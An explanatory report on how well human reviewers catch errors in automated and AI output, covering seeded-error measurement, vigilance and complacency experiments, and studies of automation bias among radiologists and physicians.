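To measure false corrections, the manager needs drafts known to be correct, because planted errors only show which errors were missed. Ghanem recommends including matched items without flaws in any test that uses planted errors. When false corrections are rare, the manager needs many of these drafts. At a rate of 0.5%, the manager would have to check 200 correct drafts to expect one false correction.

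### False threats in airport baggage

Airports use seeding routinely. *Threat image projection* inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs into the images of real passengers' bags and records whether the screener notices. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022) that many countries require it. Airports use it partly to keep screeners alert, since real threats are so rare, and partly to identify screeners who detect too few.

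Some of the projected images look wrong, either because combining the two pictures leaves visible artefacts or because the resulting scene is implausible. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked screeners to rate a representative sample of the images and found that artefacts were common. A screener who spots a gun because of an odd edge around it gets credit for a detection that would not have happened with a real gun, so the measured catch rate is too high. An artefact that hides part of the gun would make the measured rate too low.

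Such a programme is also harder to run than it sounds. *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the American government, examined how the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) used its projection results. In each fiscal year examined between 2009 and 2014, some airports failed to send their results to the national database, partly because of incompatible software. GAO found that these gaps limited the TSA's ability to use the results to improve training.

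Covert tests, in which undercover testers try to get threat objects past a checkpoint, avoid the problem of artificial images, but they happen too rarely to measure individual screeners well. According to *Airport Passenger Screening*, a 2003 GAO report, the TSA treated covert results as a "snapshot" and not as a measure of screener performance.

### Do planted errors resemble real ones?

Mills's method requires planted and real defects to be equally hard to find. Briand and colleagues cite Musa's objection that planted software defects are much easier to find, because it is hard to invent defects like those that occur naturally. Two digits that a manager swaps in a report may likewise be easier to find than a model's own error, which might be a plausible misreading of a complicated table.

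In the earlier example of simple and complicated portfolios, the analyst missed 30% of the planted errors but 46% of the model's own, and so corrected 27 of the model's 50 errors. A manager who relied on the planted errors would divide 27 by 0.7 and conclude that the model had made about 39 errors and the analyst had missed 12 of them, when the analyst had actually missed 23.

Seeds taken from the model's past errors would be more realistic, but only errors that somebody noticed are available, and these are probably the easier ones to spot. Operators may also learn to recognise repeated seeds, which is one reason to replace them regularly. Alternatively, someone could recompute a random sample of released reports from the account records. Any errors this finds would be real, but if 15 of 1,000 released reports are wrong, a sample of 100 will contain only about one or two of them, so a useful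 estimate needs a large sample or many months.

### Signs that an operator is reviewing

Ghanem proposes indicators that an organisation can track over time. One is the operator's catch rate on seeded errors, both in normal work and without the model. Another is the median review time compared with the time available. A third is how often operators record their own judgement before seeing the model's, and how often the two disagree.

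He also compares the *override rate*, the share of outputs the operator changes or rejects, with the model's measured error rate. In his view, an operator who never overrides a model known to make errors is not really reviewing. This comparison would distinguish between the two firms that each logged 10 corrections. If an independent test showed that the second firm's model makes about 40 errors a month, its analyst could have caught at most a quarter of them.

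The comparison exposes bad review better than it confirms good review. An analyst who changes 50 reports when the model made 50 errors may have fixed 25 of them and spoiled 25 correct reports. The comparison can also mislead over short periods. If a model gets 2% of its drafts wrong, a batch of 50 has a 36% chance of containing no errors, and an operator who changes nothing in an error-free batch has done the job properly. Ghanem reports no test of how well these indicators predict missed errors.

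### How much review a system needs

Assumptions about reviewers also affect decisions about which AI system to buy. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for working out how much human review a system needs to meet a reliability target. The researchers tested it on 750 questions about patient records, such as whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each system answered and stated its confidence. The workflow accepted answers above a confidence threshold and sent the rest to a human reviewer. The researchers chose each system's threshold on half the cases and tested it on the other half.

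Without review, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To meet a target of 76%, however, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. Sonnet 5's stated confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Based on the published figures, about 84% of its answers accepted without review were correct, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4. Both systems exceeded the target with review, reaching an estimated 85.6% for Sonnet 5 and 82.8% for GPT-5.4. The systems state only a limited number of confidence levels, so the threshold for review can move only in jumps, and Chatrath and colleagues warn that comparisons at a single target are noisy.

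The method does not assume that reviewers are always right. It assumes that 90% of the cases sent to a reviewer end with the correct answer, but nobody reviewed the cases in the study, so this figure is not a measurement. The comparison between the systems depends heavily on it:

| Assumed share of reviewed cases that end correctly | Review needed with GPT-5.4 | Review needed with Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
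| 80% | 68.8% | 41.6% |
| 90% | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| 100% | 27.2% | 25.6% |

If reviewers never made mistakes, the two systems would be nearly equal, so a buyer who assumed perfect review would miss most of Sonnet 5's advantage.

A reviewer with a 90% success rate can also miss more than 10% of the model's errors, because the model had already answered some of the reviewed cases correctly. If the model was wrong on 40% of them, a reviewer who left the correct answers unchanged could miss a quarter of the errors and still reach 90%.

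The main analysis uses the same 90% however many cases go to review. Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge that the true rate may vary, because the threshold is designed to select harder cases. If clinicians struggle with the same records on which the model had low confidence, 90% is too high. The researchers therefore calculate the lowest rate at which each chosen threshold would still meet the target, which is 80.5% for GPT-5.4 and 67.7% for Sonnet 5. A hospital could test its own reviewers against these figures using records whose correct answers it already knows.

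## Laboratory experiments on people watching automation

A firm that switches to a better model can safely reuse its operator's measured miss rate only if people check work with few errors as carefully as work with many. Psychologists began to study how well people watch for rare events in the 1940s, after the Royal Air Force asked Norman Mackworth to find out why radar operators missed signals.

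In Mackworth's 1948 clock test, a simple monitoring task, participants watched a pointer move around a dial in small regular steps for two hours and reported the occasional double step. Detection fell by about 10% after the first half hour and then declined more slowly. If the same happens to people reading drafts, a miss rate measured early in the morning will underestimate the rate for the rest of the day.

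### What automation leaves people to do

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) applied this research to industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The rest is usually watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

Bainbridge argued that people cannot monitor automation because, on her reading of the research, even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. That overstates the result of the clock test, in which detection declined but did not collapse. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Some plants make operators write down readings to keep them alert, but Bainbridge remarks that people can write down numbers without noticing what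 they are.

Taking over is also hard because skills fade without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while a beginner makes it swing back and forth around the target. An experienced operator who has spent a long time only watching may have become a beginner again. The process is also likely to be behaving unusually when the operator has to step in, so the task takes more skill than normal. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her time depended on people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would lack this experience. Similarly, an analyst who wrote client reports for ten years before the firm bought a model has an advantage over a successor who has only ever read drafts.

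Bainbridge also pointed out that a computer often gets the job because it decides better than people do. The operator then cannot follow its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable, which she called an impossible task. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is too large to control, so she wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. A language model that states a wrong return as fluently as a right one fails without an obvious sign.

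People often suggested giving the operator more to notice, but Bainbridge thought it would be a mistake to do this by making the computer fail more often, because the operator would stop trusting it. She cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made performance worse, because operators made the decisions themselves anyway and checking the computer added to their work. A manager who plants many errors in a model's output runs a similar risk, because the analyst cannot tell them from the model's own.

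*Ironies of Automation* makes an argument but reports no miss rates. It implies that operators get worse at catching failures as failures become rarer, which later experiments tested.

### Steady and changing reliability

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested 40 people in two experiments with a flight simulation on a personal computer. An earlier report, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, describes the first experiment in detail. The 24 participants in that experiment had to keep a moving target centred with a joystick, pump fuel between tanks, and supervise an automatic system that monitored four meters, all at the same time.

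In every ten-minute block, the meters malfunctioned 16 times. When the automation detected a malfunction, a red light came on and the computer corrected the fault within four seconds. When the automation missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the shifted pointer and press the right key. The experimenters told participants to focus on the joystick and the fuel, but warned them that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

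For some participants, the automation's reliability stayed constant. It caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every block (87.5%) for half of this group and 9 of the 16 (56.25%) for the other half. For the remaining participants, reliability alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. On average, the automation therefore left both groups the same number of malfunctions to catch.

The two groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes. From then on, the group whose automation varied in reliability caught more failures in every block, and after the fourth block they caught over 80%. Detection in the constant-reliability group stayed low. When the experimenters switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group improved but did not catch up. Parasuraman and colleagues attribute the difference to complacency, which means checking an automated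 system less than its real failure rate warrants. They suggest that when a machine always behaves the same way, people form a view of it early and stop questioning it.

The level of reliability made no significant difference, which surprised the researchers. People whose automation missed seven malfunctions per block were no better at catching them than people whose automation missed two. This is some evidence against the idea that people must miss a larger share of faults as the machine improves. If that share stays the same, the better machine leaves fewer than a third as many uncaught faults. But if the groups were equal, only six people worked at each constant level, so a real difference could easily have gone undetected. Even the more reliable automation missed one fault in eight, far more than the near-perfect machines that worried Bainbridge.

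In the second experiment, watching the meters was the only task, and people detected failures very efficiently whether reliability was constant or variable. Complacency was also absent in a simulated air traffic control task from a few years earlier. People whose computer aid looked for possible conflicts between aircraft were no worse at spotting the conflicts it missed than people without the aid. An operator whose only task is reading drafts might therefore read them well. But firms that buy a model to save an analyst's time usually want to fill that time with other work, which recreates the conditions of the first experiment.

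Moray and Inagaki (2000) argued that missing a failure does not prove a person was complacent. Attention spent on one display is taken from others, so a sensible person looks at a reliable machine only now and then. Even someone who looks as often as they should will miss some failures that occur between looks. To show complacency, an experimenter would have to work out how often participants should check and show that they checked less often.

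The 1992 experiment measured detections and reaction times, but not how often people looked. The variable group's results are still a partial answer. This group had the same average number of failures to catch and the same other work, yet it caught many more without doing worse with the joystick or the fuel, so the constant group seems to have had attention to spare. Moray and Inagaki's argument is stronger when failures are very rare. If a model gets one report in 10,000 wrong, an analyst may be right to stop reading every report closely, but the client who receives the wrong one is no better protected than if the analyst had been lazy.

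### When errors become rare

A different line of research varied only how often there was something to find. Wolfe and colleagues (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had people search artificial images of baggage. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In this kind of task the image stays on the screen until the searcher moves on, whereas a signal in the clock test is gone in a moment. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (2016) makes this distinction for breast screening, where only three or four women in every 1,000 in North America have a cancer to find. A draft also stays on the screen until the analyst releases it, so in this respect the analyst is more like a searcher than a radar watcher.

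With these miss rates, a person searching 1,000 images would miss 35 of 500 targets in the first condition and 3 of 10 in the second. Targets became 50 times rarer, but the number missed fell only about twelvefold. If the miss rate had stayed at 7%, the person would have missed fewer than one of the 10. If operators behave the same way, a better model will still reduce the number of errors that reach clients, but by less than the drop in its own error rate suggests.

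Researchers have since found the effect in many kinds of search. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) lists experiments with letters, road hazards, moving displays, mammograms and pictures of skin lesions. Trained people are susceptible too, including radiologists and airport security officers, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026).

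Most explanations start from signal detection theory, which distinguishes between how well a person can tell targets from other things and how much evidence they require before reporting one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) note in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that rarity mainly changes how much evidence people require. People who expect few targets require more evidence, so they miss more targets and usually raise fewer false alarms. If the analyst's behaviour follows the same pattern, the false-correction rate will fall as the miss rate rises.

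People may also stop searching sooner, or repeat the same hand movement out of habit. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes observers who get so used to answering "absent" that they do so before they finish looking. An analyst who has clicked "approve" 300 times in a row could likewise click it again before finishing the review.

In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 60 people who searched for a coloured T among coloured Ls in 1,420 displays. The T was present in 10% of the displays for some participants and in 50% for others. After one in four displays, the program asked whether the participant had just been thinking about the search or about something else. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses this explained most of the difference in miss rates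 between rare and common targets. The evidence depends on self-reports, and asking for them so often may have changed how people searched. If the finding holds up, breaks and varied work might help an operator more than instructions to be careful.

The effect may be smaller for people who never learn whether each answer was right. Caruso and colleagues describe recent experiments on road hazards and abnormal blood cells in which rare targets changed people's decisions only when people received feedback on their accuracy. With feedback, a long run of confirmed "absent" answers teaches people that there is little to find. Yet Dewis and colleagues gave no feedback and still found that people missed rare targets more often. Most operators are not told whether they were right to approve each draft, so the laboratory figures may overstate the effect for them. But they still see how rarely they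 find anything, which could create the same expectation.

The effect has been hard to remove. Wolfe's group later tested seven remedies, and according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one increased the detection of rare targets. That remedy inserted short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback, but it also increased false alarms. A manager could imitate it by occasionally giving the analyst a batch full of seeded errors and then giving feedback on the results, though the analyst might also make more false corrections.

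### The same events with and without an aid

None of these results gives the miss rate of people who do the same job without a machine. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka compared performance with and without a machine in a study of 80 students. Each student flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes, following a moving target with a joystick while watching a map and a set of gauges. Students had to press a button when the aircraft passed a marker on the map or when one or more gauges entered a red zone, which happened 100 times over the eight flights.

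Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned them that the aid could fail, but said the map and gauges were always accurate. The aid announced 88 of the events correctly and failed to announce six. A student who waited for it to announce those six would make an *omission error*, missing a problem because the automated system did not point it out. For six others, the aid gave advice that the map or gauges contradicted. A student who followed this advice made a *commission error*, following wrong automated advice although better information was available.

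The students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events on average, and those without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Aided students also followed the wrong advice 3.92 times out of six. Only one of them never followed it, and nearly a quarter followed it every time. Even so, the aided group did better over all 100 events:

| Events handled correctly, on average | With the aid | Without the aid |
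|---|---|---|
| 88 events that the aid announced correctly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 6 events that the aid did not announce | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| 6 events with wrong advice from the aid | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Skitka's discussion gives the aided group's accuracy on the six unannounced events as 65%, but the reported mean of 2.44 misses out of six implies 59%, and the group's total of 88.67 is correct only with the lower figure. The aided group made commission errors on 65% of its six opportunities, so the discussion probably reports that rate by mistake. The unaided students' near-perfect score on the unannounced events is partly due to the scoring, which counted any response, even a wrong one, as a detection. The same rule applied to both groups, so it does not explain the gap between them.

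The students who supervised the aid handled an average of 88.67 events correctly, while a machine that acted on the aid's announcements would have handled 88. The students correctly handled 5.64 of the 12 events that the aid got wrong but mishandled 4.97 of the 88 that it got right. In the report's earlier terms, their miss rate was 53% and the equivalent of their false-correction rate was 5.6%. At those rates, supervision would have lowered the score if the aid had been wrong on fewer than about 11% of events. The comparison is rough because the aid could not press the buttons itself and busy students may have mishandled some events only by responding too slowly.

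The aided students underestimated the machine's reliability, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. Those who felt that it relieved them of responsibility for the map and gauges made more errors of both kinds, but they reported this feeling in a questionnaire after the flights and may have been explaining their mistakes to themselves. The two groups performed about equally well on the joystick task, so the aided students did not put the attention they saved into it.

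Skitka concludes that omission errors come from having an automated aid rather than from a general lapse in attention. But the aid also cut the number of times a student had to notice something unprompted from 100 to six. People miss rare targets even without automation, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of relying on the aid from the effect of having so few targets left to find. An analyst working with a good language model would both rely on it and have few problems left to find.

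Professionals might do better than students, who have little training and nothing to lose in a simulation. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots had to deal with ice on the aircraft. Pilots made more correct decisions with an accurate aid than with none, and fewer with an inaccurate one. Many followed wrong advice even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. Wrong information harmed their decisions more when the aid recommended an action than when it only described the icing. Professional skill evidently did not prevent commission errors, although a simulated emergency carries less risk than a real one.

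Another objection is that laboratory machines fail far too often. Skitka's aid was wrong on 12 events out of 100, a rate no airline would accept. The research on rare targets suggests that people would miss a larger share of failures if failures were as rare as they are in practice, and experiments by Bahner and colleagues suggest the same. Their participants supervised a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, between 21% and 75% of participants accepted it, depending on the experiment. People who had never seen the aid fail, even in training, were more inclined to accept its diagnoses without full checks. An hour in a laboratory cannot reproduce years of faultless service, so the miss rate for the first failure after such a period remains unknown.

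### Failing to look, or looking and disbelieving

A person who follows a machine's wrong advice may never have looked at the contrary evidence, or may have seen it and trusted the machine more. Skitka tried to separate these explanations with written scenarios. In one, 70 students imagined hearing a bang and smelling smoke while piloting a plane with two engines. The computer reported that engine 1 was on fire and recommended shutting it down, but the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. Each student chose an engine 18 times, as the experimenters varied the stated reliability of the computer and of the gauges and the distance to the nearest airport. The reliability levels were 50%, 80% and a highest level that Skitka gives as 90% in some places and 99% in others.

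Skitka scored each choice as +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges. The average was 0.01, so the students as a group favoured neither. They mostly followed whichever source was more reliable, and split about evenly when the two were equal. Skitka argues that people weigh the evidence sensibly when both pieces are in front of them, and so infers that the students in the flight simulation followed wrong advice because they did not check the instruments.

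The average hides differences between students, whose scores clustered around −0.33 and +0.33, with some leaning towards the computer and others towards the gauges. The scenario also gave the exact reliability of each source, which an analyst comparing a draft with the account data would not know. The experiment shows that people can weigh evidence fairly when someone sets out the conflict for them, but it is weaker evidence of what they do when they have to discover the conflict themselves.

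Students showed a different preference in two further scenarios, about an overheating car and a nuclear reactor, where one source indicated that action was needed and the other that it wasn't. They tended to follow the source that indicated action, at least when acting was safe or when doing nothing might be dangerous. In the reactor scenario, the average score was 0.36 when the computer indicated that a shutdown was needed and −0.38 when the gauges did. In the flight simulation, the aid's wrong advice was always to press a button, so a preference for action may account for some of the commission errors. An analyst might likewise accept a model's suggestion to change a correct figure more readily than a suggestion to leave a wrong one alone.

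Manzey and colleagues tracked more directly which readings people opened before accepting a diagnosis, using a version of the life-support simulation in which each reading appeared only after a mouse click. Their results suggest that people made commission errors in three ways. Some did not open all the readings they needed, some opened readings that contradicted the aid but discounted them, and some opened such readings without taking in what they showed.

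In the earlier experiments by Bahner and colleagues, most people who accepted a wrong diagnosis had not checked everything, which supports Skitka's view that failing to look is the more common problem. Putting the account data beside each draft would help an analyst who never opens the account, but not one who reads 4.1% in the draft and 1.4% in the data and sees no difference, or who notices the difference and assumes the data are out of date.

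## Experiments on people checking AI output

In Skitka's flight simulation, students let through about half of the aid's errors. Professionals working in their own field might do better because they have more training. Most of the detailed evidence on professionals comes from medicine, where a biopsy or a later diagnosis can show which answer was right.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms and rate them on BI-RADS, a standard scale for describing findings in the breast. The radiologists saw a rating suggested by a supposed AI system before recording any judgement of their own. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

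| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Correct over all 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | about 62% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | about 64% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | about 71% |

The last column is the average of the other two, weighted by the 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions. Someone who accepted every suggestion would have scored 70%. The two less experienced groups scored lower because they rejected about a fifth of the right suggestions and corrected few of the wrong ones. At these rates, even the very experienced radiologists would introduce more errors than they corrected if the system were wrong on fewer than about 28% of images. However, people would probably overrule a more accurate system less often.

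The experiment is poor evidence of what happens in a clinic. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and diagnosis, notes that the system was simulated, that its error rate was far above that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the answers. The researchers chose which incorrect ratings the system gave, and these may have been more or less plausible than a real system's mistakes. With 12 errors in 40, readers were also reminded often that the system could fail, and they might miss a larger share of errors if errors were rarer. Dratsch and colleagues had no unaided readings of the same images for comparison, so the 12 mammograms may have been harder to read than the others, though that could hardly explain a drop of 60 percentage points.

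### How much experience protects

The inexperienced radiologists trusted the system much more than themselves. They gave its accuracy a median rating of nine out of ten and their own skill a two, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias, and Mammography Assessment*.

Two other studies found that long experience could remove the effect of wrong AI output. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms (weak, bulging sections of artery) in 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. Judging by the study's counts, the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm in half the scans. On those scans, inexperienced readers gave the lowest suspicion rating in 63% of readings without AI and 23% with it. Very experienced readers did so in 63% of readings both times. *Diagnostic accuracy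 of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (2025) tested medical students and physicians on ear infections, using an index in which a value above 1 means that the AI led people towards wrong diagnoses. Students scored 1.4, and physicians with at least 11 years of experience scored 0.9.

The aneurysm result comes from only 30 readings per group, and the five very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment still misread more than half of the wrongly labelled images. Experience seems to help, but how much it helps varies too widely for an organisation to infer someone's miss rate from their seniority.

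### When the AI overlooks a cancer

*Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) compared radiologists' aided and unaided readings. Six radiologists decided whether patients needed a follow-up scan, using the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart. Half the patients had lung cancer. In the first session the radiologists worked alone. In the other three, they saw a verdict of "normal" or "abnormal" that they believed came from an AI, without first recording a fresh opinion. The verdict was wrong on 12 of the 90 X-rays (13%), four with cancer and eight without.

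The experimenters varied whether they told the radiologists that the AI's verdict would stay in the patient's file. In the last session they also drew a box around the suspicious area whenever the verdict was "abnormal". The analysis left out one radiologist, who had seen through the cover story. The remaining five made these errors on the 12 X-rays with wrong verdicts:

| Session | Cancers missed | Unnecessary follow-up scans |
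|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Verdict kept on file | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Verdict deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Verdict kept on file, suspicious area boxed | 20.7% | 80.5% |

The radiologists recognised nearly all of the four cancers on their own but missed between a fifth and a third of them when the AI called the X-ray normal. The eight healthy patients were evidently hard cases, since radiologists ordered scans for half of them even without the AI. When the AI was right, the radiologists were more accurate with it than without it. Five radiologists judging four cancers make only 20 readings per session, so the difference between missing 33.0% and 20.7% is two or three readings.

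Sánchez describes a 2026 eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI. When the AI failed to mark a cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 39%, compared with 71% on the same cases without AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* adds that readers in these cases fixed their eyes on the images less and for shorter periods. They seem to have searched less because the AI had marked nothing, which fits Skitka's view that people often fail to look. The study was small, though, and the researchers deliberately included an unusually large share of AI errors.

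Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, used a commercial AI system and left its errors as they were. Three radiologists, working in pairs and discussing doubtful cases together, read 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, first without AI and then with it at least six weeks later. On its own, the system missed 118 of the 379 cancers and flagged 15 of the 379 healthy women, an overall error rate of about 18%.

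With the AI, the radiologists found 284 cancers, compared with 307 without it. They missed 39 that they had found earlier and found 16 that they had missed earlier. They also recalled 71 fewer healthy women, and the average time per mammogram for the two readings fell from 21 seconds to 13. The AI mostly led readers to drop a suspicion. One radiologist changed 102 readings from positive to negative, including those of 32 women who had cancer, and only four from negative to positive.

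The radiologists' results moved towards the AI's own, which had few false alarms but many missed cancers. A second reader who shifts this way adds less than you would expect from their unaided record. These results do not show that the AI is harmful overall, because fewer than one woman in 100 has cancer in ordinary screening and unnecessary recalls also do harm.

### Physicians checking text from a language model

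A study by Biro and colleagues (2025) comes closest to the analyst's task of reading drafts. Twenty primary care physicians edited AI-written replies to 18 messages from fictional patients before "sending" them (PcMED Project, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*). Four of the drafts (22%) contained an error. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the errors: a misspelt medicine, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a failure to recognise signs of a blood clot, and a reply that treated a child's life-threatening complication of diabetes as a stomach bug.

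The physicians missed two thirds of the errors on average, and only one physician fixed all four. Each error got past at least 13 of the 20 physicians, but only seven to nine sent the faulty draft unedited. So at least four physicians edited each faulty draft and left the error in. These replies would have appeared as reviewed in a log of edits. No group wrote replies from scratch, so the study cannot show how many physicians would have overlooked the blood clot without a draft.

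*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians had the model's real recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three cases. Physicians could form their own opinion before consulting the model. About 70% consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

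Blinded reviewers scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning. The average score was 84.9% with the real recommendations and 73.3% with the altered ones, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The scores include cases without inserted errors, so the drop on the faulty cases was presumably larger. Both groups had access to the model, so the trial does not show whether advice that is wrong half the time is worse than no advice.

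Physicians can also make too little use of a good model. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through six difficult cases, some with GPT-4 and some with only their usual resources. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. Nobody measured why physicians using the model scored lower than the model alone. They may have asked the wrong questions, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. Dismissing correct suggestions would be the opposite of automation bias, and would show up in a one-operator workflow as false corrections.

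People also follow bad advice from other people. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert.

All of these professionals are physicians. Checking may work better in programming or law, where people can run the code or look up the citation, but only if they suspect an error and the test would expose it.

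### Explanations

An explanation might help the operator question a model's answer. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases, either without a model or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. The output was a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with brief reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The radiologists saw it before giving their answer. The researchers kept the model's own errors and added none.

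| Output | Model's own accuracy | Radiologists followed a right diagnosis | Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis | Gain over no model, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% | 5.0 |
| List of five | 65% (first on the list) | 75–88% | 63–80% | 2.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% | 12.2 |

The ranges depend on whether the model's explanation was correct. Only the gain with step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant.

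Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists recognise the model's errors, but their figures give this limited support. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with an answer alone. Much of the benefit may have come from the model being right on one more case in 20 and from radiologists accepting right answers more readily. An analysis that allowed for the model's accuracy still favoured step-by-step reasoning, but the advantage was not significant on cases where all three kinds of output were right or all three were wrong.

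The list of five did the most damage when its first diagnosis was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list looks complete, so people stop considering diagnoses that aren't on it. A list might be a better choice with a more accurate model.

The model alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists. The radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning must therefore have introduced more errors than they corrected, even though they rejected about 70% of the model's wrong diagnoses. They could reject a wrong diagnosis without finding the right one, and because the model was right four times out of five, rejecting even a small share of its correct answers can add many errors. The explanation was also about 190 words long, three times the length of the answer alone, which would add substantial reading time for an analyst with 1,000 drafts.

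An explanation's content may matter more than its length. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters who saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and judgment were less accurate on the items it got wrong than raters without help. Those who saw only its searches and the evidence it found showed no such loss. An analyst might do better with a link to the relevant page of the client's account than with a paragraph on why the draft is right. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* mentions a randomised study of clinicians in which explanations did not fully make up for a biased model.

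### Judging before seeing the answer

Ghanem predicted that reviewers who see a model's verdict first will share more of its errors. The natural remedy is for reviewers to form their own judgement before seeing the model's. *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with clinicians, compared showing them the AI's opinion before and after they formed their own. Clinicians averaged 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they saw it second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Clinicians using conventional resources averaged 75%, and the AI alone scored 87%.

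Clinicians who had the AI's opinion first did better on the final diagnosis and the next steps for the patient, by a statistically significant 8.9 percentage points. Similarly, Spitzer and colleagues cite earlier research on decision aids in which suggestions helped physicians much more before they had formed a hypothesis than afterwards.

These results are evidence against judging first as a way to raise overall accuracy, but they do not refute Ghanem's prediction, which concerns only the cases the model gets wrong. Suppose a model is right on 87 of 100 cases. If judging first led clinicians to catch three more of its 13 errors but reject six more of its correct answers, they would get three fewer cases right overall, even though their check had become more independent. To detect this, a trial would have to report results separately for the cases the model got right and those it got wrong.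 Judging first also takes time, since the analyst would have to compute each client's return before opening the draft.

### Warnings and training

The clearest improvement came from warnings that varied by case. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a 2026 trial in which 72 physicians diagnosed six cases and could consult a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation for each. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a numerical rating with a green, amber or red light. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half, with a 95% range of 1.4 to 13.9.

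The trial tested both parts of the warning together, so it cannot separate their effects. The light was based on the average rating of three other language models, so it not only reminded physicians to be careful but also gave them a second check that directed their attention. The researchers had written the errors themselves, so the other models had no particular reason to share them. If several models misread a case in the same way, the light would stay green and might make the physician less careful. The trial therefore probably produced a more favourable result than a test on ChatGPT's natural errors would.

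The evidence for general training is weaker. All 44 physicians in the earlier Pakistani trial had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically, and wrong recommendations still lowered their scores. The trial had no untrained physicians for comparison, so it cannot show whether they would have done worse without the course.

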